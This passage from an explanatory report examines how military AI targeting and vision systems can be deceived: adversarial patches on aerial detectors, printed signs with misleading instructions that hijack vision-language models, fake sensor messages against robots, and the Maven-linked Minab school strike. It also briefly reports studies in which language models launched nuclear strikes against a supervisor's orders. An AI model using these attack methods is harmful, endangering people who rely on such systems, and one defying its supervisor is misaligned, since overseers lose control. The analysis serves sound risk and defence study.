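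War is also noisier than Go, and a trick that people can understand may survive the confusion of battle better than one that only a computer can carry out. Smoke, weather or bad luck could spoil a trick that depends on an exact sequence of events. The Go expert who used the ring attack did not need an exact sequence. He learned a general idea from the automated attacker's games, adapted it to whatever the bot played, and won against programs whose networks he could not query. The automated attacker, which relied on predicting exact replies, transferred poorly to other programs.

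Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The affected programs have much in common, including training by self-play, whereas weapons software often learns from labelled images or recorded data. Flaws in weapons software may be easier or harder to find than those in Go programs, and the Go results don't show which.

### Captured, copied and purchased weapons

The biggest difference between the experiments and a war is the attacker's access to the victim, but an enemy can get similar access. The researchers only had to feed KataGo positions and observe its output, without reading its internal settings. Wang and colleagues note that anyone who can run a copy of the program can do this, including a copy bought commercially. KataGo's website offers every network for download. Weapons makers don't do that, but their products also end up in other people's possession.

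An enemy can capture a weapon, as the US Navy did with the German acoustic torpedoes. If a drone lands intact, its captors can show it one scene after another and record what it selects. If they can only operate the whole drone, each trial takes as long as it would in the field, which is far too slow for the kind of training used against KataGo. But if they can extract the software, they can run thousands of trials at once on their own computers. Encryption that prevents extraction, or a lock that stops a lost drone from operating, would therefore deny an enemy much of the access the researchers had to KataGo.

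An enemy can also steal a copy from a developer or supplier without the owner knowing. Exports are a third route, because a foreign customer needs a working weapon and may later resell it, lose it in battle or change sides. Replacing the software after a known loss helps less than one might expect. The December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo differed from the one that the first attacker had trained against, but retraining an older attacker was enough to beat both, though the researchers had access to the new versions while they retrained it.

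The results with human players suggest that an enemy may not always need access to a weapon to find an attack that beats it. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open system and then use it against a closed one. Ring attacks worked on FineArt, a program whose code is private, probably because its designers used much the same methods as everyone else. Two armies that build their targeting software from the same public models and data could also share weaknesses, and each could look for flaws in the other's software by studying its own.

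## Tests of how machine vision and sensors can be deceived

KataGo received an exact description of the board, but a drone has to work out what is in front of it from camera images. An enemy can change those images by changing the scene, without touching the drone's software.

A *detector* is a program that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each one a label and usually a confidence score. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels on thousands of pictures. The detector can come to rely on any pattern in the pixels that helps, including patterns a person would not use. If most cars in the training pictures stand on asphalt, for instance, asphalt can raise the score for "car". A detector may therefore miss an object that a person easily recognises.

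A detector can fail when conditions differ from those in its training, even if nobody is trying to fool it. Someone can also fool it with a disguise or, after studying the software, with an adversarial input, which is an image or object designed by computation to make an AI system misjudge it. Unfamiliar conditions and crude disguises have easily caused detectors to fail, but adversarial inputs have worked much better in the laboratory than outdoors.

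### Misplaced confidence

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Its developers first had it search for one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanting view, and then for several missiles using a second sensor that looked almost straight down. With the second sensor's data, the program was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence level was still 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

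Confidence scores come from the same training as the labels, so they can be badly wrong on unfamiliar images. A commander who used 90% as *p* in the firing rule would fire even when a wrong shot did almost nine times as much harm as a right one did good. If *p* was really 25%, firing made sense only when the harm was less than a third of the good. If the harm and the good were equal, he would expect to gain 0.8*G* per shot but would lose 0.5*G* on average. Requiring a higher score before firing may not help, because the wrong answers have high scores too.

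Simpson blamed the training data, and more varied data would probably have helped. But such data is harder to get for weapons than for self-driving cars. As Defense One points out, developers can photograph pedestrians from every angle much more easily than they can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles.

### Marines in a cardboard box

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, once tested a robot meant to detect people approaching a squad. Paul Scharre tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises it. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a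 fir tree in front of him.

The Marines needed no access to the software, though they knew what it had been trained on. Eight successes in one day would be too few to rule out the robot detecting up to about 30% of such attempts. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023. A detector trained on more varied pictures would probably do better against the fir tree disguise, but someone would have to think of each disguise or collect enough data to include it by chance.

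### Computed patterns seen from the air

Researchers with full access to a detector can calculate how each part of a printed pattern affects the detector's scores. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested such patterns on three real cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres up. The patterns cut the cars' average scores by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and where the pattern lay. Strips on the ground around one car cut its score by 57%, which suggests that the detector relied partly on the background.

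Some of the effect may have come from just covering the roof. Random patterns digitally pasted onto cars lowered scores by 29% in one location and 51% in the other, but the researchers did not try random patterns on the real cars.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a failed attempt to deceive object detectors in the Mojave Desert. The researchers put patterns four feet square on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patterns were meant to make detectors report objects that were not there and miss real ones nearby. In digital tests, they cut one detector's accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.02. On the real Jeep, the researchers found no frame in which the patterns worked.

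The printed patterns worked in close-up photographs, so printing was not the only problem. The researchers suspected scale, because shrinking the pattern to 89.5% of its size in a digital example removed the effect. Du and colleagues had designed their patterns for the locations and heights at which they later filmed, but an army hiding a vehicle can't choose how high an enemy drone will fly.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used a simulator to measure how distance changes the effect of a computed decal placed on vehicles. They tested the decal on a program that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle.

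| Height of the camera, looking almost straight down | Share of attempts in which the decal worked |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 18% |
| 40–50 metres | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 4% |

From farther away, more of the decal's detail blurs into single pixels. Averaged over all heights, the decal worked 29% of the time when viewed within 10 degrees of vertical and never beyond 60 degrees. It barely affected four ordinary detectors, performing at most 2.6 percentage points better than a decal of the same size without a computed pattern.

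The researchers also printed the decal for toy-sized metal cars and photographed them from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 13%, so it doesn't contradict the simulator's prediction of 12%. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the 13% limit to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

A pattern that works only at close range may take effect too late to hide a vehicle. A drone diving at 30 metres a second would pass through the most effective band in the table in under half a second. If its software had already identified the vehicle from higher up and kept tracking it, the decal might have no effect.

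Weather also weakens these patterns. In Du and colleagues' digital tests, simulated rain, snow, fog and other changes reduced the effect of one roof pattern from 71% to 62%. But bad weather also makes the detector less accurate when there is no pattern. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that it lowered the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 34% in a similar digital test.

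### Tests on current models

Newer models remain vulnerable, at least in digital tests. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested six detectors and five *vision-language models*, which can follow written instructions about an image. All were small enough to consider for use on a vehicle or robot. The researchers used full knowledge of each model to compute a square pattern, which they pasted onto images of people. To exclude failures caused by covering part of the body, they counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square.

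The patterns defeated the detectors in 18% to 78% of these images and the vision-language models in 9% to 58%. Patterned T-shirts that other researchers had designed against older detectors had no effect on any of the 11 models. Replacing a model can therefore make an old pattern useless, but an attacker who obtains the new model can compute a new pattern.

The models also failed in different ways. Some returned no box, leaving a weapon with nothing to shoot at. Others returned a normal-looking box in the wrong place, and a weapon relying on it might fire at whatever was there. On street scenes unlike the training images, one vision-language model failed less often overall (35% of the time instead of 58%), but its rate of boxes on neither the person nor the pattern rose from 1% to 30%.

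Vision-language models can also read, and in *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited this with printed signs that gave misleading instructions. The highest success rates were 95.5% against an aerial tracking program, 72.8% against a simulated drone choosing where to land, and at least 87% against a real robotic vehicle. The attackers had no access to the models' internal workings, but they could test signs on the models beforehand and knew what task instructions the models had received. Written instructions would not affect a simpler detector. People can read the signs too, so a supervisor who was watching might notice the trick.

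### When the attacker does not know the model

Printed patterns deceive machine vision much less often when the attacker doesn't know the software. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods of hiding road signs against four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, 28 failed completely. The overall success rate was 7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers.

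But the other two combinations worked every time. An enemy who could try all 30 on a captured weapon would keep those two, but without a weapon he would have to guess which ones worked.

One likely reason for the failures is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work at every look. If it works at 90% of looks and the looks are independent, it will hide the sign through 20 looks only 12% of the time. Memory helps a fake sign succeed, because the car needs to detect it only once. A fake that works at 10% of looks would succeed within 20 looks 88% of the time.

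In a weapon, the same kind of memory would reduce missed threats but increase false alarms. Requiring several consistent detections before firing would reduce false alarms, but the weapon would miss more threats and take longer to fire.

Adding a second type of sensor involves a similar choice between missing real targets and being fooled by decoys. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the vehicles in one DARPA programme combine cameras with laser ranging or thermal imaging, so its testers must consider several sensors. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle from the camera 60% of the time, and the thermal sensor independently misses it 10% of the time. If either sensor is enough to identify a target, the weapon misses 6% of such vehicles. If both must agree, it misses 64%, but a decoy then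 has to look right and give off the right heat.

*Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that attacks built for convolutional detectors work poorly on newer, transformer-based ones, and introduces a digital attack designed for transformers.

Woo and Lee suggest looking for abnormal patterns on vehicles and comparing successive video frames, since a pattern that hides a car in one frame may produce odd changes over several. At 25 frames a second, comparing ten frames takes 0.4 seconds, a delay that could be acceptable for many weapons. But they cite benchmark results showing that a defence can locate patterns well without reliably restoring detection.

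### Robots attacked and defended in turn

Most of these tests used a fixed defence. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues instead had AI coding agents write attacks and defences for simulated robots over eight rounds. After each round, both sides saw the code their opponents had just used. The attacks sent false messages, including fake sensor readings, inside the robot's software rather than fooling a camera, so an attacker would already need access to that software.

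One robot was a self-driving car on a 60-metre route without traffic. In 40 drives under attack, it reached its goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and collided six times. In the second round, it ran out of time on all five drives. The defender then added a backup program that controlled the car directly, and all five drives in the third round succeeded. But the backup was programmed to stop controlling the car if another program was also sending commands, and the car crashed in the fourth round after an attacker sent some.

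By the eighth round, the car was reaching its goal despite attacks on its perception, planning and failsafe systems. The researchers do not report a similar recovery against the attacker that sent rival control commands or the one that combined several methods.

The other robot was a humanoid that had to walk three metres. Without a defender, 30 of 40 attacks stopped it. The researchers then repeated each attack three times with the defender active. In the 90 repeats of the 30 attacks that had stopped it, the robot finished only 11 walks. The successful attacks included gradually drifting position reports and rival motor commands. The defender did better against false tilt readings. It tightened a filter, and the robot then finished two of three walks.

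The other ten attacks had failed without a defender, yet the robot finished only 14 of 30 walks against them with the defender active. Overall, it finished 25% of attacked walks without a defender and 21% with one. It always finished when the defender was active and nobody attacked, so some attacks may have made the defence itself interfere with the walk. Luck could also explain part of the difference, because the researchers ran each attack only once without the defender.

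These results come from one eight-round series per robot, on very simple tasks. They are still a warning against judging a defence by whether it stops the last attack, a problem that also appeared in the Go experiments.

### Why the risk to real weapons is unknown

Armed forces rarely publish the error rates of their targeting software, so researchers mostly test public models. A military system may have better sensors and private training data, or it may have been trained on too few pictures of the targets that matter. Success rates for deceiving public models therefore can't show how often a particular weapon would fail.

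DARPA says that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Its SABER programme is assembling a team to attack such systems in field exercises. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract in May that includes field tests, so the work is still under way.

Wooden decoys, by contrast, have already drawn missile fire in Ukraine. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a pattern computed to fool machine vision is most interesting if it works better than the cheap decoys and covers armies already have. A tarpaulin or a dummy requires no knowledge of the enemy's software. An army that found a working pattern would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none exists.

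## Whether more reliable AI would remove the trade-off

Most of the failures described so far involved rule-based computers, poorly prepared crews or software trained on too few examples. AI has improved quickly, so better software might make weapons both fast and accurate.

Speed and accuracy trade off because gathering evidence takes time, so software that extracts more information from each observation reduces the trade-off. The neural-network version of Wald's test made fewer errors than competing methods while using fewer video frames. Two sensors that fail for different reasons can together settle a question in a second that one alone could not settle in a minute. A computer can also compare radar tracks with flight plans faster than a person can read one line of a display, and danger does not lower its threshold for firing. Aboard the Vincennes, the computer correctly showed the airliner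 climbing while a petty officer shouted that it was descending.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published analyses of more than 100 million miles of driving and found that its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company was assessing its own product, but the mileage is large. Driving requires quick decisions from imperfect sensor data, so the result is evidence against any general rule that a machine must be less accurate than a person to be faster.

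On 11 November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, so the episode would not have raised its injury rate, but the company still paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars went on working in city streets. A car that can't interpret a situation can usually pull over, whereas an air-defence battery that stops for the same reason may let a missile through.

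### A smaller trade-off, or none

Another look is useful only if it could change the decision. In the Iraqi sky of 2003, there were 4,000 friends for every enemy. If shooting a friend is counted as equally bad as missing an enemy, a sensor that is right 90% of the time at each look must read "enemy" five times in a row before one more reading could no longer change the decision. A sensor that is right 99% of the time needs only three "enemy" readings in a row.

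If each look takes two seconds, the first sensor needs ten seconds and the second needs six. When the crew has 20 seconds, both sensors finish in time and there is no trade-off. When it has eight seconds, only the second sensor finishes. When it has four, neither does, and the crew must still choose between a hasty shot and a late one. So better AI shrinks the trade-off overall and removes it in some engagements. An enemy can bring it back with faster weapons, as Russia tried to do with its jet drones.

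A faster processor also can't make some evidence available sooner. Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed, but it would have had to wait for the aircraft to turn.

### Spending accuracy on speed

A force with a better sensor can decide sooner, make fewer errors, or do some of both. The table uses the same two sensors, and the observer stops taking readings once one kind outnumbers the other by a set number.

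| Sensor and stopping rule | Average number of looks | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% right, lead of four | 5 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 99% right, lead of two | 2 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 99% right, lead of four | 4 | 1 in 96 million |

A commander who expects the enemy to fire after three looks has a good reason to choose the middle row, even though the bottom row is quicker than the top row and almost free of error. (That error rate depends on the looks being independent. A few friendly aircraft with broken transponders would make it far worse.) With the middle row, he gets almost no extra accuracy from his new sensor. This is not necessarily a mistake, because in the noisy duel better sights also made it right to fire from farther away.

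Commanders can also respond to better accuracy by ordering more strikes. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing and a force then makes three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises by half. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Even at a very good error rate of one in 1,000, 13,000 targets would include 13 mistakes.

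Whether the extra strikes are worth those mistakes depends on how much they help win the war. By July, the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war has been difficult for many other reasons, and nobody knows how it would have gone at a slower pace, but it is evidence that striking targets quickly is not enough by itself to win a war.

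### How many trials it takes

The more reliable a weapon becomes, the harder it is to measure how reliable it is. If it errs with probability *q* in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without an error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below *q* need this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires

*n* ≈ 3/*q*.

Showing that a weapon errs less than once in 100,000 trials therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a single failure.

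That standard is reasonable. Even if Patriot had shot down only one friendly aircraft per 100,000 sorties, it would have had a one in three chance of shooting down at least one during the coalition's 41,000 sorties in 2003. To demonstrate that rate from combat alone, the Army would need more than seven campaigns of that size without Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft.

A weapon that is reliable enough may also fail the test. One that errs on average once in 200,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without an error. If it errs once during the test, testers need about 474,000 trials in total to reach the same confidence.

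Running 300,000 ten-minute trials one after another, day and night, would take almost six years. Most would have to be simulations, which can run millions of cases but contain only the situations that somebody put into them. Waymo could count crashes on the streets where its cars operate, but armies spend most of their time at peace, and after a strike they often cannot find out who was there.

Updates make this harder because a retrained network is a different program, so some of the old evidence no longer applies. The Go program that researchers hardened against ring attacks became worse at ordinary Go, which testing only its defence would not have revealed. Completing 300,000 trials within Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models would mean finishing one about every nine seconds, though the target covers AI in general and weapons may take longer.

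Many weapons do not need such strong proof. If a wrongful attack by a cheap interceptor drone over empty fields would do little harm, an error rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable, and 3,000 trials without an error are enough to show it. The testing requirement becomes unmanageable when a weapon must operate among many friendly forces or civilians and each mistake does great harm.

The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble the war. An enemy looks for the situations that a weapon handles worst, as the attackers trained against KataGo did. A weapon can therefore err once in 100,000 ordinary trials and still fail nine times in ten against one trick. More sensors and better training may make such tricks harder to find, but random trials cannot show that none exist.

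Inspecting the software would be an alternative to counting failures. Arms inspectors once measured neutrons from warheads to tell a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to show that AI has no comparable measurement to reveal in advance that a program will do something harmful. Researchers who study what networks compute internally have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

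### Does reliability keep pace with capability?

More capable models are not always proportionally more reliable. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, including launching nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's orders. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these, and playing a president is very different from classifying a radar track. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about today's weapons, but they show that better reasoning does not always bring better judgement.

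Figures on military software are scarce and old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. Its developers have had more than two years to improve it, so it may have caught up with the analysts. A commander judging whether it has become reliable would also need the new figure for bad weather, because a program can raise its average a good deal just by getting better at easy pictures.

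### When every copy makes the same mistake

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen one at a time or all at once, a point Scharre made about autonomous weapons in 2016.

Suppose a confusing signal reaches 100 batteries, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft because of it. If the batteries err independently, there is about a 10% chance that at least one fires and about a 0.5% chance that two or more do. If they all run the same program and receive the same signal, there is a 99.9% chance that none fires and a 0.1% chance that all 100 do. The expected number of friendly aircraft shot down is 0.1 in both cases. But an air force can replace one aircraft, and it might lose the war if it lost 100 at once.

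Shared errors also weaken the usual remedy of adding a second check. If two programs are each wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong only once in a million. If they share a tenth of their errors, both are wrong about once in 10,000, 100 times as often. An army could buy its second program from another company, but this helps less if both companies trained on the same data. In Go, networks of two different designs had the same weakness in handling rings of stones.

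Human crews can also share errors because they train with the same drills. But they usually vary more than copies of a program. The crew of the frigate Sides, for example, recognised the airliner that the Vincennes was about to shoot down. Copies of a program are easier to fix, however, because one good update repairs them all, provided the first failure is small enough for the owner to survive. In a civilian case, Waymo paused nationwide over mistakes involving only several cars because it could not assume that the others would behave differently.

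### The school in Minab

Even a program that never misreads its data will make mistakes if the data are wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports more than 170.

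AI had sped up the steps before the Tomahawk launch, which makes the strike relevant here, but the missiles did not choose their own target, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. Wood and colleagues put software that recommends targets in a separate category, where one of the main worries is automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a computer suggests.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases listed the whole compound as military. But a wall appears to have separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One American analyst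 noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended first-day target. Work on target lists, which had once taken hours, took minutes. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that some users had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

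Palantir may be right that the software did what its designers intended. The missiles hit the building they were sent to. A drone with perfect vision and aim would also have destroyed the school if it checked only that the building matched the one on the list.

Other people think more AI would have saved the children. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human analysts who maintained the target list. He argues that software could have found the school by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet. His article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg's, which had the advantage of sources involved in the review, but the two largely agree about the outdated record. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence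 behind a target. It has reportedly caught some anomalies already, which supports his argument about the remedy.

So better software can correct an error that was once beyond its scope. But somebody has to think of the error first, and in this case that happened after the strike. Larry Lewis, who proposed "tactical patience", told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. He thinks the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of whether a person or a machine made the decision.

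The Pentagon had fewer people to check targets. According to Torpey, its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Reviewing 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would take one person about four working weeks and ten people about two days.

Planners could have postponed this one doubtful target until somebody had looked at a recent photograph, and they would have lost very little of the surprise. The compound had been on American lists for years and could not move. Striking many sites at once does have military value, because an enemy who survives the first strikes can disperse or shoot back. But planners chose the pace, which Bloomberg's sources said left less time for further confirmation. The mistake happened even though the trade-off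 between speed and accuracy was already small in this case.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and that the United States had committed a war crime by launching it. The United States has not accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November 2026. Investigators had reportedly submitted their work in April, according to *Letter re Minab 7.13.26* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026) cites an October news report claiming that officials meant to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Until the findings appear, the evidence that over-reliance on AI contributed to the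 strike consists of what anonymous officials have told journalists. The evidence for the outdated record is stronger, because anyone can look at the commercial satellite images.

### What US rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires realistic tests of hardware and software, including against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If a weapon changes through further machine learning, testers must examine it again. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

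Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from the senior review. This fits the firing rule, since *G* is very large in those cases. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so officials have to judge how many trials are enough.

These reviews don't cover software like Maven because it recommends targets and is not itself a weapon. Even for weapons, there is disagreement about which ones count as autonomous. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security is broader because it requires any AI that the agencies adopt to be reliable and robust.

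In 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check that weapons tests are good enough, because it doubted that the armed services would test their own weapons strictly. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to about 45 and to stop using contractors. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services run most of the tests, so the number of trials does not have to fall. But the office has fewer people to examine test plans just as the Pentagon is buying many more autonomous systems.

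The Pentagon's changes in 2026 have mostly aimed at speed. In July, Hegseth put a single manager in charge of uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In October, he issued a directive to speed up work on weapons against drones, and a spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Another memo aimed to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

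Tower 22 is a good argument for this hurry, because the base had asked for a weapon that could shoot drones down and headquarters had refused. The military could also approve purchases faster without testing weapons less, since cutting duplicate paperwork would not make a weapon less accurate. A counter-drone weapon may need only a few thousand trials for use at a remote desert base, but it would need far more for use beside a busy airport, where almost everything flying nearby would be friendly.
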